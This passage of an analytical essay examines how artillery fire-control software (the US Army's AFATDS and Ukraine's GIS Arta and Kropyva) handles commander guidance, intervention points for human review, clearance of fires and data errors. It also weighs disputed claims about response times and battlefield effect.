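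Officers could also test guidance before using it. Youngblood and his colleagues describe plans with up to 99 phases, each with as many as three alternative courses of action and separate guidance for each. AFATDS compared the alternatives by measures such as how many tasks the artillery could support and how many rounds it would need. A staff could learn from the comparison that a plan needed too much ammunition, but not that they had misunderstood the commander, because the comparison used the guidance they had entered.

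There is better evidence that AFATDS was fast than that units wrote good settings for it. Boutelle and Filak report that it processed missions in 10 to 50 percent of the time allowed by Army training standards. Noble and Meisenzahl wrote that an operational test with the 1st Cavalry Division in August 1995 had validated the first version, and the Army approved production that December. All four men worked on the programme. Neither result shows whether the settings matched what commanders wanted. The Army could have tested this by giving several staffs the same spoken guidance and comparing their settings.

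Users in Iraq and Afghanistan sent 107 comments and recommendations, but these do not settle the question either. The improvements that AFCEA describes mostly concern radio links, displays and the tracking of friendly units.

The plans behind the settings may have been incomplete. Captain Samuel White, who had trained brigade staffs at the Army's National Training Center, complained in *Field Artillery* that brigade fire plans often ended after the last long-range engagement and left out the close fight. Subordinate units then had to fill the gap, and the transition did not go as the brigade had imagined. White was writing about plans on worksheets, not AFATDS databases, but a staff with no plan for the next phase has no new guidance to enter when that phase begins.

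### An attack that reaches a town

Guidance can be sensible for one phase and wrong for the next. In a computer-simulated exercise, the 1st Cavalry Division faced more than 1,000 enemy artillery pieces at a time. General Leon LaPorte and Colonel Odierno explain in *Field Artillery* that they would rather shoot at questionable targets, as long as someone had cleared the fire, than let real ones escape. That choice was defensible in a simulated battle against so much artillery.

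Suppose a brigade adopts the same attitude for an attack across farmland, and its staff enter it into AFATDS. The enemy withdraws sooner than expected, and the brigade halts at the edge of a town it had planned to bypass, where many of the inhabitants remain. A radar then traces mortar fire to a point among the houses, and nobody has changed the settings chosen for farmland.

| Setting written for the attack | Effect in open country | Effect at the town's edge |
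|---|---|---|
| Mortars are high-payoff targets | The guns answer quickly | The mission still goes ahead of others, which leaves less time to examine it |
| Target selection standards are loose | Fewer mortars escape | A slightly wrong location may be a family's house |
| Cluster shells are the preferred munition for mortars | They cover crews and vehicles over a wide area | They scatter explosives across streets and gardens |
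| The map has no restriction around the town | None is needed on the planned route | Nothing in the map data stops the mission |

Each setting works as the staff intended. The 1st Cavalry Division's version of AFATDS could automatically turn a radar detection of a high-payoff target into a fire mission, so there might be no observer who had seen the houses. An officer who checked the location on a good map would see the problem at once. In 1996 he might have needed a paper map, because the division did not yet have electronic maps that accounted for terrain and elevation.

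The quickest remedy is to draw a no-fire area around the town, which takes one entry and does not require the staff to reconsider every priority. But it also prevents the brigade from using artillery against a mortar in the town that is killing its soldiers, so the commander will soon have to say what he wants done in that case. He might accept a single gun with an observer watching, or insist on infantry. The attack guidance could not have told the staff which he would choose, because nobody had asked him.

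A brigade that had foreseen the halt could have prepared a separate phase with guidance for the town, but someone would still have had to put it into effect. The division's planning workstation could not make every other AFATDS in the division switch with it. Youngblood and his colleagues wanted units to agree on a procedure for changing over at the same time. If the brigade switched and a reinforcing artillery battalion did not, they would be working from different guidance. The software also did not update the enemy's dispositions as they changed, so an operator had to get that information elsewhere and enter it.

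Developers planned to automate part of the change. Majors John Ellis and Daniel McCormick wrote in the same issue of *Field Artillery* that the 1997 version would let operators define trigger events, which were reports that would make AFATDS begin a new phase or start a prepared fire plan. A report that the brigade had reached the town could then load the town's guidance. This would help a staff that forgot to change the guidance, but not one that hadn't planned for being in the town. A mistaken report could also load attack guidance while the brigade was still in the town.

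Staff officers are responsible for replacing old settings, just as they have always had to replace old orders. But AFATDS keeps applying a setting they have forgotten, whereas officers working by hand who forget an old instruction fall back on their own judgment, for better or worse.

Staffs can also keep a decision out of the settings. In the same exercise, the 1st Cavalry Division had a special mission that concentrated nearly all of its artillery on one target. A brigade commander had to request it by radio, and only the commanding general or one of his assistants could approve it. A division could require the same approval for any fire into a town. But the 1st Cavalry fired its special mission only 13 times, while a single artillery brigade in that exercise answered enemy guns and mortars more than 650 times, too many for a general to give each one the same attention.

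## Intervention points and clearance of fires in AFATDS

Guidance settings shape what AFATDS recommends. Whether anyone examines the recommendation before the guns fire depends on where the staff has set the software to stop and who must still approve the mission.

### A missile target and an air corridor

*Joint Targeting with the Advanced Field Artillery Tactical Data System (AFATDS)* (Hughes, 1995) follows a single mission from the first report to the firing unit. Major Dan Hughes worked at the Air Land Sea Application Center, which writes joint procedures for the US services. He described how the system should work, since its first version had only just finished its operational test.

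An intelligence source detects an enemy surface-to-surface missile. The report goes to AFATDS at the corps's deep operations coordination cell, the staff responsible for attacks far behind the enemy's front line. AFATDS checks the high-payoff target list and pairs the target with a weapon, apparently an Army missile, whose path would cross an air corridor. AFATDS can detect the conflict because an Army liaison team at the air operations center, the headquarters that directs the air war, has entered the corridor in the database.

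When a mission must be coordinated before it continues, an amber warning appears in the corps operator's intervention window. The operator accepts the warning with an "OK", and AFATDS sends a message to the liaison team, where the target appears on the display with a handshake icon. A member of the team clicks the icon and approves or denies the request on behalf of the air operations center. If the team member approves, AFATDS sends the mission to the firing unit.

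The liaison and the corps operator can each stop this mission, but they know different things about it. The liaison can find out which aircraft are using the corridor, so his approval means that the outgoing missile should not hit one of them. He has probably not examined the intelligence report. If the target reported as a missile is really a fuel truck, the corps operator is the only person in the scenario who is well placed to question the report.

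Hughes wrote that the process could be streamlined "in the optimum system with no operator intervention" at the corps cell, and that planners had meant AFATDS to work this way. The liaison would still have to approve the mission, but only because its path crossed a corridor. If the path were clear, a report could apparently become a fire mission without anyone at the corps reading it.

A commander's policy could also weaken the liaison's position. General Tommy Franks, who led US Central Command, described a different procedure for Army missiles in a 2001 interview with *Field Artillery*. When the land commander needed to protect his forces from enemy fire coming from beyond the fire support coordination line, well forward of his troops, he fired and notified the air operations center, and aircraft had to get out of the way. Under this policy the liaison receives a notice instead of a request,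 although the missile, corridor and software may be the same as in Hughes's scenario.

### Stopping all missions, some missions or none

Each headquarters' AFATDS has its own intervention points, which are rules that determine which missions are held for an operator. A mission that matches one of these rules waits at that headquarters until the operator acts on it. Any other mission goes automatically to the next headquarters or to the guns.

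Major Vince Weaver of the Army's artillery school explained in *Field Artillery* in 1996 that a request stopped at every TACFIRE computer on its route, and an operator had to act before it could move on. With AFATDS, the commander had to decide where and why he wanted a person involved.

In the same issue, Captains Henry Hester and Marc Mann described several kinds of rule:

- By type of target. Missions against tanks might go straight through while others wait.
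- By type of mission. A commander might want someone to look at every request for illumination shells.
- By weapon. Missions that AFATDS assigns to mortars might all proceed without review.
- By mission value, the score from 0 to 100 that AFATDS gives each request. Everything below 50 might stop.
- By conflict with guidance. Only missions that break the commander's rules would stop.

For the operator, the choice works out roughly as follows.

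| Setting at his headquarters | What he sees | What he can change |
|---|---|---|
| Stop every mission | Each request, with the recommended attack and any warnings, before it moves on | He can approve it, deny it or specify a firing unit |
| Stop only exceptions | The same details, for the missions that match the rule | He has the same choices for those missions, but the others do not wait for him |
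| Stop none | Targets on the map and the status of each mission | He can change the settings for later missions or try to stop the guns by radio |

Stopping every mission for review gives the operator the most control, but the guns then have to wait for him. If requests arrive faster than he can read them, he must either delay urgent missions or approve some after barely looking at them.

Stopping only exceptional missions for review leaves the operator more time for those that need it, provided that the rule selects the right ones. A rule that stops every mission with a value below 50 sends him the least important missions. This helps save ammunition on minor targets and answer urgent requests quickly, but it is a poor safeguard against mistakes, because an observer can misidentify an important target as easily as a minor one.

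The effect of the value rule can also change without anyone editing the rule. Hester and Mann explain that AFATDS calculated a target's value from two weights, one for its broad category and one for its specific type. For a type on the high-payoff list, the software averaged the two weights. For any other type, it halved the category's weight and ignored the type's weight. In 2001 the 4th Infantry Division gave the category of enemy fire support a weight of 96, according to a planning table in *Field Artillery*, and gave the ten entries within it weights between 91 and 100. If AFATDS used the same formula then, every entry on the list would have had a target value of at least 93.5, while an enemy gun left off the list would have had a value of 48.

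Target value is only one of the four weighted parts of the mission value, but an officer who adds a weapon to the high-payoff list could easily push missions against it above 50. That would remove the operator's review of those missions, even if the officer only wanted faster fire.

An intervention rule can stop missions that conflict with guidance so that an operator reviews them. Hester and Mann recommend this rule to commanders who do not want a computer to refuse a request from their own troops. If AFATDS recommends denying a mission because the report is too old, for example, the operator may overrule it. The rule does not catch missions that are wrongly approved because the guidance itself is mistaken, since those missions do not conflict with the guidance.

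Even with no intervention points, a mission can stop for clearance. AFATDS checks each mission against the fire support coordination measures and unit boundaries in its database, adding a buffer distance for the weapon's effects. If it finds a violation, it sends a clearance request to the unit that set the measure, and processing stops until that unit approves or denies the mission. The liaison in Hughes's scenario receives his request in much the same way.

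The 4th Infantry Division's procedure for firing on enemy artillery stopped almost no missions for human review. Chief Warrant Officer Eric Moran and Lieutenant Colonel Dominic Swayne described it in *Field Artillery* in 2001, after Moran had tried it in an exercise at the National Training Center. A radar tracked incoming shells back to the weapon that had fired them. If the weapon was on the high-payoff list, AFATDS sent a fire mission directly to a firing unit "without user intervention". The division had made its clearance decisions beforehand. It accepted radar targets throughout its area beyond the coordinated fire line, but left a three-kilometre buffer in front of the line because its rocket launchers had a two-kilometre danger zone.

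In this procedure people chose the list, the line and the buffer, but did not have to choose the individual gun. Moran and Swayne wanted to automate as many decisions as possible, and the case for speed is strong when enemy artillery keeps shelling one's own troops. But the division had to know about every friendly patrol beyond the line. In *Field Artillery* in 1996, Samuel White, by then a major, had told staffs to put a no-fire area around each team forward of the line. If they could not track a team well enough to do that, they were to move the line beyond any place where the team might reasonably be.

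### Sending requests to the guns first

AFATDS let commanders remove the points where a fire request stopped for human review, but requests still passed through one headquarters after another. In 2001 Major General Toney Stricklin, commandant of the artillery school, complained in *Field Artillery* that calls for fire went through the fire support cells of the company, the task force (a battalion with attached units) and the brigade, in that order, before they reached the guns. He wrote that they should in theory have moved at the speed of electricity but did not. He called this sequence "archaic" and traced it to TACFIRE.

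Infantry officers had noticed the delays. Lieutenant Colonel Robert Leonhard had just criticised the artillery in *Army* magazine. Stricklin strongly disagreed with parts of the article but conceded that commanders in close combat no longer had immediately responsive artillery. He proposed sending each call for fire to the firing unit first. While that unit planned the attack and computed its aiming data, AFATDS would check the target against the commander's intent and coordinate clearance.

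Suppose the company, task force and brigade each need one minute to check a request, and the guns need three minutes to prepare. The mission takes six minutes if these steps happen in sequence and three if they all start at once.

Stricklin did not settle whether the guns must wait for an answer, and a headquarters' chance to object depends on this. If the guns must wait, each headquarters has gained time, because it can use all three minutes without causing a delay. A headquarters that is too busy to reply still holds up the mission, as it did before. If silence counts as consent, a busy brigade loses its chance to object after three minutes, and an officer who spots a problem a little later has to stop guns that may already be firing.

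Sending requests to every level at once would also give the brigade more to read, because it would have to check requests that the company is about to reject. When requests arrive in sequence, the company and task force can remove duplicates and mistakes before the brigade sees them.

AFATDS already treated silence as consent for urgent air support. Major Alford Williams, who helped set the Army's requirements for the software, explained that each headquarters received a copy of a request while the original continued up the chain. The staff responded only if they found a problem, by sending the message "Denied" to the requesting unit and the center handling the request. An aircraft usually has to fly to the target, so a late objection may still arrive in time. Loaded howitzers leave less time for an objection, although more than the seconds that air-defence crews often have.

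Chief Warrant Officer Millard Lowry had suggested a safer compromise in a 1996 letter to *Field Artillery*. In his brigade's procedure, a radar sent the location of an enemy mortar to the infantry brigade's fire support officer, who began clearing the mission. The artillery battalion received a message about the same mortar at the same time, so it could start making its own decisions while it waited for the officer's order to fire. If he preferred to send a nearby infantry platoon, the artillery had wasted little effort. The procedure saved some of the time that Stricklin later wanted to save, but the artillery still did not fire if the brigade did not respond.

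Weaver had warned against the simpler solution of bypassing headquarters and linking an observer directly to the guns. A second observer might attack the same target, the battalion might send a mission to a battery that was already busy, and staffs who did not know about the mission could not warn of friendly troops nearby. He thought well-chosen intervention points would be just as fast and would keep the other headquarters informed.

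The Army does not seem to have switched every unit to Stricklin's route. Later in 2001, his successor was still defending the artillery in *Field Artillery* against doubts about its responsiveness. Lieutenant Colonel James Nemec and Colonel Thomas Caldwell, who trained fire support staffs at the National Training Center, described the standard digital route in *FA Journal* (2021). A call for fire went from the observer through the fire support cells at each level, passing their intervention points, to a firing unit. Stricklin had wanted to abolish this sequence. Some units may also have used other routes.

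### Who cleared fires in practice

White's 1996 article gives the most detailed account of clearance in a brigade. Most of the heavy brigades he had seen at the National Training Center had no reliable procedure for clearing fires, and Army doctrine did not give them a standard one. These brigades generally used one of three shortcuts.

The most common way to clear fires was to look at the brigade's map. If no sticker marked a friendly unit at the target's location, an officer declared the location clear. Some staffs asked the observer whether he was sure the target was enemy, which did not tell them who else was nearby. Others called the subordinate unit responsible for the ground, whose staff often looked at their own map.

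White thought that none of these methods worked. Over the previous year, poor clearance had led to an average of seven simulated friendly-fire incidents per rotation (a brigade's stay at the center), with 31 soldiers counted as lost. In another 25 missions per rotation, the artillery fired within 500 metres of friendly soldiers without causing casualties. White does not say how many missions the brigades fired in total, so the figures do not give a rate per mission. They also come from exercises with simulated shells, at a time when few brigades had AFATDS.

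White proposed asking the troops on the ground. If a brigade's observer wanted to fire into a task force's area, the brigade would call the task force on two radio networks at once and read out the target's location. The task force would repeat the call to its companies, and the answer would come back the same way. The commander of the troops in that area could delegate the coordination, but had to approve or refuse the fire himself. White wrote that a practised unit could do this in "surprisingly little time", but gave no figure.

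Hughes expected AFATDS to reduce friendly fire by replacing paper maps with digital ones. White warned that maps are "never accurate enough", however proud a staff is of its tracking. His objection applies to digital maps too, because a symbol on a screen is as out of date as a sticker on paper if the platoon has moved since its last report. However, with a digital map the software can check every mission against every symbol, which a tired officer may forget to do.

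Figures for how long clearance took are scarce. In the same issue of *Field Artillery*, Colonel David Ralston and Captain Rodney Lusher gave an illustrative planning example in which the call for fire and the data processing took ten minutes and the firing another five, so a battalion could attack only four targets in an hour. Their brigade used TACFIRE at a training center in Germany. The example does not separate clearance from the rest of the processing.

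By 2021 observers had handheld devices that could take a target's location from a digital map and send it as a text message. Yet Nemec and Caldwell found that units at the National Training Center struggled to keep digital links working between observation posts and guns, and immediately went back to voice radio. Soldiers were especially likely to do this when fighting was intense and time was short. Many could not fix their equipment, and part of the problem went unreported because the Army counted a fire support vehicle as fully ready if its chassis met the standard, even when its digital targeting equipment did not work.

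This makes the effect of intervention points hard to judge from the design. A commander may have set AFATDS to pass missions against tanks without stopping, but if the observer has to call by voice, someone must hear the request and pass it on or type it in, and that person can question it. Radio failures therefore helped keep people in the process and gave them a chance to object where the commander had not planned one.

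In Iraq, some coordination took place outside AFATDS. In a 2018 *Fires* article about an artillery brigade's work there, Christopher Thompson, a retired targeting specialist, wrote that Navy and Air Force staffs in several locations prepared targets in JADOCS, a separate program for coordinating attacks between the services. Firewalls between networks made it difficult to give these staffs access to the web version of AFATDS. Thompson does not say how long it took to clear a mission.

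Another officer's account in the same issue of *Fires* describes the kind of information about a target that a database may leave out. In June 2017 Captain Geoff Ross's battery planned to help Iraqi troops who were attacking an eight-storey hospital building held by Islamic State fighters in Mosul. Two howitzers would move within sight of the building and fire directly at particular windows, which is outside the usual AFATDS mission. American advisers near the fighting warned that the building might be so badly damaged inside that a large shell could pass through it and land among civilians or friendly troops. The battery worked out fuze settings, partly from approximations, to make the shells explode at or inside the building. Commanders cancelled the raid because the plan for the ground attack had changed.

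A map could have shown the hospital, the Iraqi positions and the streets behind. Only people on the ground were likely to know the condition of the inside walls, and they had to know about the planned shot before they could explain why that mattered.

### Wrong and missing data

AFATDS raises a warning when a mission conflicts with its records, so it gives no warning if the relevant record is missing. Suppose a brigade draws a no-fire area around a scout team but forgets to send it to the division's artillery. If a radar then detects an enemy gun close to the scouts, the division's AFATDS will find no conflict, and a rule that stops only violations would let the mission through. Stopping every mission would give an operator the chance to object, but he would be looking at the same incomplete map. White told staffs to send no-fire areas to the headquarters above, below and beside them. A radio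 call to the scouts' own unit would provide a second check.

Data can also look more precise than they are. The Army's Firefinder radars had an optional function that combined all detections within a 238-metre radius into a single location, to keep too many reports from filling the radar's memory. AFATDS would display the resulting target like any other map coordinate, but Moran and Swayne warn that it could be more than 200 metres from the real weapon.

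An error of this size can defeat the check for duplicate missions. Suppose the averaged radar location is 200 metres from a mortar, and an observer reports the mortar's location correctly. If the staff have set AFATDS to treat reports within 150 metres of each other as duplicates, it will process two missions, and one will miss the mortar and may hit something else. If they increase the distance to 300 metres, AFATDS will flag the duplicate, but it will also recommend denying a mission against a second mortar 250 metres from the first. An operator who reviews the denials might save that mission if he has another source on the second mortar.

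Raytheon reduced one source of mistakes by rebuilding much of the interface after its engineers worked with users. AFCEA describes the new interface as closer to ordinary Windows programs, with icons and pull-down menus. But Thompson reports that the web version of AFATDS accepted at most 12 aim points for a target, while the brigade in Iraq had some targets with 15 to 22. Its staff had to build each of these targets twice, which took longer and gave them more opportunities for error.

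The web version also let more people change the settings. Bailey (2014), in *Global fires coordination provides multiple strike options for the commander*, announced it as Fires Command Web, a browser application for soldiers without AFATDS hardware. They could set intervention points, create or delete targets and map areas, and run a "What If" analysis to choose the best effects for a target. The analysis Bailey describes helps a soldier decide how to attack a target, but it would not confirm that the observer had identified the target correctly.

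Thompson lists complaints about Fires Command Web from tests and a review in 2016. Its permissions were "too liberal", and it did not add a digital signature to its processes. He gives no example of harm. But users could delete map areas and choose which missions would stop for review, so a mistaken change could remove a safeguard, such as a rule that all missions into a town stop at a commander's headquarters. The commander needs to know who can change such a rule, and without a signature the staff might find it hard to establish who had changed it.

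### AFATDS since 2014

Bailey reported in 2014 that AFATDS and JADOCS would merge into one web-based planning system. Thompson opposed the merger in 2018. He considered AFATDS reliable for divisions and smaller units, but argued that it lacked the processing capability for the larger joint operations that JADOCS handled. The same tests and review had found that AFATDS's weapon-target pairing was less efficient than the services' specialised software for choosing munitions. Because Thompson wanted to keep both programs, he had reason to stress AFATDS's faults.

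Newer software draws on AFATDS data. MSS Training Hub's *TM 40B Fires*, a manual for artillery and air-defence staffs, explains how to use the Maven Smart System, which combines data from several military systems and displays them for planning and targeting. According to the manual, Maven does not replace AFATDS, and the older systems remain authoritative for processing missions and carrying out engagements. The site does not appear to be an official Army site, so this is weak evidence of AFATDS's status in 2026. If the manual is right, a staff officer can find and study a target in Maven, but the fire mission must still go through AFATDS and is subject to the intervention points and map restrictions entered there.

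## GIS Arta and Kropyva: sending targets to dispersed guns

When war began in eastern Ukraine in 2014, Russian forces could shell a Ukrainian position within fifteen minutes of finding it. Adrien Fontanellaz, a Swiss military historian, attributes 80 percent of Ukraine's losses in the first months to Russian artillery. Ukraine's army had little money after years of neglect, so the defence ministry accepted help from volunteers, some of whom wrote gunnery software for ordinary phones and tablets.

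### Programs that are easy to confuse

Kropyva (Ukrainian for "nettle") came from the charity Army SOS. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine's Secret Weapon, 'Kropyva' Software* dates the group's software work to 2015, while HelloUA (2024) dates Kropyva to 2014. It started as a ballistic calculator, according to the newsletter Ukraine's Arms Monitor, which summarises a May 2025 study of Ukrainian military software by the security expert Kateryna Aniskina. It was therefore first used for technical fire direction, but it now also has a map that works offline. A soldier can mark an enemy position on a tablet, and Kropyva sends the mark to nearby guns.

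GIS Arta (short for "geographic information system, art for artillery") is mainly a tool for tactical fire direction. It gathers target reports from many sources and matches them with available shooters. Ukrainian programmers wrote it with a British company, according to Kim's *Ukraine Destroys Russian Troops with 'Uber App' Program*, which summarises a 14 May 2022 report in *The Times* for Korean readers. Kim identifies two of the programmers only as Volodymyr and Viktor.

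Press accounts often confuse GIS Arta with Kropyva. Fontanellaz calls Kropyva a form of Uber for artillery, while New America's *How Ukraine’s “Uber for Artillery” is Leading the Software War Against Russia* (2023) applies the nickname to GIS Arta. GIS Arta's makers also use it, according to Techsvet.cz's Czech article *Říká se mu „dělostřelecký Uber“*.

New America traces GIS Arta to Yaroslav Sherstyuk, an artillery officer, and to a third program, his earlier ArtOS, but it has probably merged separate programs. dev.ua's *Ukrainian developer invested over $100,000 in MilTech applications* lists ArtOS among Sherstyuk's products, along with UKROP, a firing calculator that gunners have used since 2014, but does not list GIS Arta. Students and professional developers built ArtOS at an engineering school in Dnipro, according to the project's site, ArtOS (2017). The site also reported that Ukraine's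 president said in November 2017 that more than 70 percent of the artillery and missile forces had ArtOS. Figures for one program could easily have been attributed to another.

### From a report to a shell

When a drone pilot sees a Russian howitzer, somebody has to decide that it is worth reporting and mark it on the map in Kropyva. GIS Arta can also take reports from rangefinders, smartphones and radars supplied by NATO countries. It is not public whether a person must approve a radar detection before GIS Arta treats it as a target.

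Somebody should then confirm the report. Kim places "target confirmation" before the choice of weapon but does not say who confirms the target or on what evidence. Some of this checking happened outside any gunnery program. In an interview translated by Low (2023), two colonels of Ukraine's 43rd Artillery Brigade recall that their officers telephoned residents in early 2022. A resident described where a shell had exploded, perhaps behind the vegetable gardens, and the officers looked for the place on a Google map. Residents could provide information that no database held, but a frightened resident could also be wrong. The colonels thought fire was several times less effective when the shooter could not see the target.

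The software clearly does much of the next step, matching targets to weapons. New America lists the target's type, its position and the range as the variables, and describes a check on munitions, in which a mortar team might be assigned soldiers in the open and a howitzer a vehicle. GlobalData's *How radars, reconnaissance and software are shaping the artillery war in Ukraine* describes a simpler method that sends requests to the nearest available weapons. Either account would fit the filter-and-rank method. New America also writes that the algorithm "optimizes", but the ranking formula is not public, so the word is weak evidence that GIS Arta compares several targets with one another.

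The sources do not make clear whether GIS Arta or a person assigns the mission. New America describes GIS Arta as assigning missions to artillery units, but also describes a screen on which a user selects a target and the batteries in range light up. If the software assigns the mission, a person needs to act only to change its choice, but if it just highlights the batteries in range, a person has to choose one. Kobzan, a Ukrainian serviceman who teaches geographic information systems, supports the first version in *GIS for the Armed Forces of Ukraine. Two Components of Victory* (2022), writing that GIS Arta selects the weapon and provides the coordinates automatically. Techsvet.cz, drawing on *The Times* and the developers' site, reports that the software picks the most suitable weapon but that a commander can send the coordinates to a particular unit. Most likely, GIS Arta recommends a weapon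 and a commander sends the mission, though units may have used it differently.

Kropyva probably leaves more of this decision to its users. Ukraine's Arms Monitor describes it as lacking command functions, while UNITED24 Media lists giving orders among its uses. Both can be right if an order in Kropyva is just a message that a commander writes. In that case, a mark on the map shows a battery where the howitzer is, but someone with authority over the battery still has to order the fire.

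Units mark themselves as open for jobs in GIS Arta, so a battery can opt out of the matching. It is not public whether a battery can decline a mission after receiving it, or whether a command post must approve each mission or can cancel it. GlobalData notes that rules of engagement still affect how quickly guns respond, which suggests that somebody applies them but doesn't show at which step.

Markov (2025) explains in *A Change in the Way Artillery is Used* that Ukrainian batteries now spread single guns among as many as eight or nine prepared positions, while the command post stays hidden, often in a dugout. Ukrainian gunners learned from watching Russian batteries deploy in a line, with 20 to 50 metres between guns and five or six ammunition trucks parked together behind them. One hit on the trucks could put the whole battery out of action. An automated fire control system computes separate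 aiming data for each Ukrainian gun, but Markov does not say which program does this.

Kim reports that GIS Arta also calculates when each scattered gun should fire so that their shells land together. If one gun's shell needs 40 seconds to reach the howitzer and another's needs 25, the second gun fires 15 seconds later.

Dispersing the guns changes who is present to object to a target. Markov cites a deputy commander of Ukraine's artillery, who says that an officer at the firing position no longer controls all the guns. Crews now get their data from the battery command post, from another gun, or from a stored list of targets, which they can call up without using the radio so that the enemy cannot trace a transmission. Using the list may give a crew more say over when it fires, but a crew keeping radio silence may also miss a message that civilians have reached the wood.

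Markov wants crews to receive the mission before they leave cover, because waiting for it in the open adds at least a minute of exposure. The safest time to question a target is also before leaving cover, because once the gun is in position, a crew risks its lives by asking for another look at the drone video.

### What a taxi app has in common with a gun line

The Uber comparison explains how an army can scatter its guns and still use them. Uber drivers are spread over a city and report when they are free. A passenger does not need to know where any of them are, because the software looks for one close enough to help. In much the same way, an observer using GIS Arta does not need to know where the guns are.

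Closeness matters less for guns than for taxis, because a shell covers an extra five kilometres in seconds, while a taxi takes minutes. It matters more that the gun is in range and has a suitable shell.

The comparison also leaves out the chain of command. A free driver can usually take the next passenger, but a brigade commander may be holding an idle battery for a dawn attack. Not every observer can reach every gun, either. According to Ukraine's Arms Monitor, Kropyva exchanges data quickly and directly, but not with neighbouring battalions, so the best-placed gun may never receive the target if it belongs to one of them.

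A bigger omission from the ride-hailing comparison is ammunition. A battery has fewer shells for the next target each time it fires, while a driver can finish one trip and start another. This mattered in Ukraine, where New America reports that Russian artillery outnumbered Ukraine's by 20 to one on parts of the front. It describes GIS Arta as checking whether a munition suits the target, but that check does not establish whether the target is worth one of the last ten shells. AFATDS let a commander limit a unit's fire to save ammunition. It is not public whether GIS Arta has a similar setting. If it does not, a person has to hold the battery back.

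Ride-hailing drivers can also turn down passengers, but the only evidence that Ukrainian gun crews have the same freedom is a button that marks a unit as available. People who use the comparison to suggest that batteries pick their own missions are assuming that freedom.

The most serious difference is that a passenger gives her own location, wants it to be right and can correct the driver by telephone, while an observer gives the location of somebody else, who has no chance to correct it. GIS Arta offers some protection. According to Kim, it marks schools, hospitals and other civilian sites on the map in different colours, and Techsvet.cz adds that it recognises the user's own units to help prevent friendly fire. But the colours protect civilians only if someone looks at the map and acts on them. AFATDS went further by holding a mission that crossed a map restriction until the responsible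 unit answered. Whether GIS Arta ever does this is not public.

### Twenty minutes, one minute and fifty seconds

The best-known claim about GIS Arta is that it cut the time needed to attack a target from 20 minutes to about one. Kim and Techsvet.cz both took the claim from *The Times*, but Kim puts the new time at one to two minutes, measured from receiving the enemy's location to starting the attack.

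Kobzan, writing two months later, also gives a figure of 20 minutes but measures it from a different starting point. His figure covers preparing to shoot, including entering the coordinates and firing. He says GIS Arta reduces the "processing time" to between 30 and 45 seconds, but processing may cover only part of that preparation. He cites a November 2015 profile of Sherstyuk for the shorter figure. If the figure comes from there, it predates the 2022 invasion and may well describe Sherstyuk's own software.

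Repetition has made the figures look better supported than they are. An article quoted in Isegoria's *No Western artillery system is as capable* (2022) defines the 20 minutes as Kobzan does, and makes nearly the same claim that no Western system matches GIS Arta's accuracy. The article appeared two weeks before Kobzan's paper, and the two are probably not independent sources.

The claim about the PzH 2000, a German self-propelled howitzer, comes from a different source, Euromaidan Press' *NATO calls new software developed by Ukrainian Army an “Artillery Uber”* (2022). It cites an interview that NATO's Assistant Secretary-General for Emerging Security Challenges gave to an outlet identified only as EW. He said Ukrainian soldiers could prepare the howitzer to fire in 50 seconds, while German and Dutch forces needed 20 minutes. The article does not name the software, so it is not evidence for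 GIS Arta in particular.

| Account | Earlier or comparison time | Time with the software | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim, on GIS Arta | 20 minutes | 1 to 2 minutes | From receiving a location to starting the attack |
| GlobalData, on GIS Arta | 20 minutes | Under 1 minute | "Some" responses to requests for fire |
| Kobzan, on GIS Arta | 20 minutes | 30 to 45 seconds | Preparing to shoot (before), processing (after) |
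| New America, on GIS Arta | Not given | 30 to 45 seconds | From acquiring a target to a fire mission |
| Euromaidan Press, on unnamed software | 20 minutes (German and Dutch forces) | 50 seconds | Preparing a PzH 2000 to fire |
| Fontanellaz, on Kropyva | 3 minutes | 1 minute | Engaging an unplanned target |

Fontanellaz reports that Kropyva made gunners three times faster against unplanned targets, which implies a drop from three minutes to one. He also reports that the time to deploy a howitzer battery fell by a factor of five, to three minutes, which implies that it used to take 15. Deploying and then engaging would therefore have taken 18 minutes under the old system. That is close to the 20 minutes other sources give, so their figure may include getting the guns into position. If it does, the fair comparison on Fontanellaz's figures is with the four minutes needed to deploy and engage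 with Kropyva, not the one minute needed to engage.

Figures for other programs also suggest that firing on a target takes minutes. Noosphere's *ArtOS Software Protecting National Security* (2016) claims that ArtOS cut the time to acquire a target and fire "by up to four times", which would turn 20 minutes into five. Ukraine's Arms Monitor gives times of about 30 minutes without ARMOR, a newer application that calculates fire for mortars, howitzers and tanks, and five to seven minutes with it. These claims are also promotional, but more modest.

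Ukrainian gunners very likely became faster, because a tablet computes an aim more quickly than a soldier with printed tables and a digital message can skip several radio operators. But none of these accounts gives the number of missions timed or compares the same crews with and without the software. The NATO comparison is especially hard to interpret, because German and Dutch crews may have spent part of their 20 minutes on safety checks that a Ukrainian crew under fire left out.

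How much time the figures leave for human judgment also depends on which interval they measure. If only the aiming calculation fell to 45 seconds, an officer might still spend five minutes studying the drone video beforehand. But if the whole process from first report to firing took a minute, the officer would have time for little more than a glance at the video.

### The river crossing of May 2022

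GIS Arta became famous after Ukrainian forces defeated Russian troops trying to cross the Siverskyi Donets river in May 2022. Kim gives the estimated Russian losses as 73 tanks and armoured vehicles and about 1,500 personnel. In the headline, Kim credits the defeat to GIS Arta, calling it the "Uber app".

The developer, Volodymyr, was more careful. He said GIS Arta held information about the situation on the river and had assigned targets to suitable weapons there, but added that "we cannot say that only this was used". His statement is good evidence that Ukrainian forces used the program, because he had reason to claim more for it and didn't.

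A Ukrainian engineering officer described a crossing of the same river, possibly the same crossing, in a thread that Daily Kos' *Ukraine update* summarises. From the Russians' starting point he predicted where they would build a pontoon bridge, how many sections it would need and how long the work would take. Ukrainian forces prepared under cover of fog and smoke. They waited until the Russians had placed seven of the eight sections the bridge needed, then opened fire with artillery. Aircraft then bombed the Russian positions.

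If his account is right, the important judgments at that crossing were where to look and when to start shooting. Automatically sending each target to a gun as soon as the target appeared would have started the shooting too early. GIS Arta may have helped the gunners hit many vehicles quickly once the shooting began, which could have made the losses much heavier. Showing that it decided the battle would require the mission records and an estimate of how the same guns would have done with radios and paper maps.

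### Use in 2025 and 2026

Kropyva has become more visible than GIS Arta. UNITED24 Media reports nearly 200,000 installations, and Ukraine's Arms Monitor puts its users in the hundreds of thousands. In a defence ministry survey of about 10,000 service members, Kropyva, Delta and the air-defence program Virazh-Tablet were the most frequently used systems. The Ukrainian Ground Forces' page *Missile Forces and Artillery* names Kropyva as the software that helps artillery units coordinate fire and does not mention GIS Arta. Gunners may still use GIS Arta, but accounts from 2022 are weak evidence of how many do.

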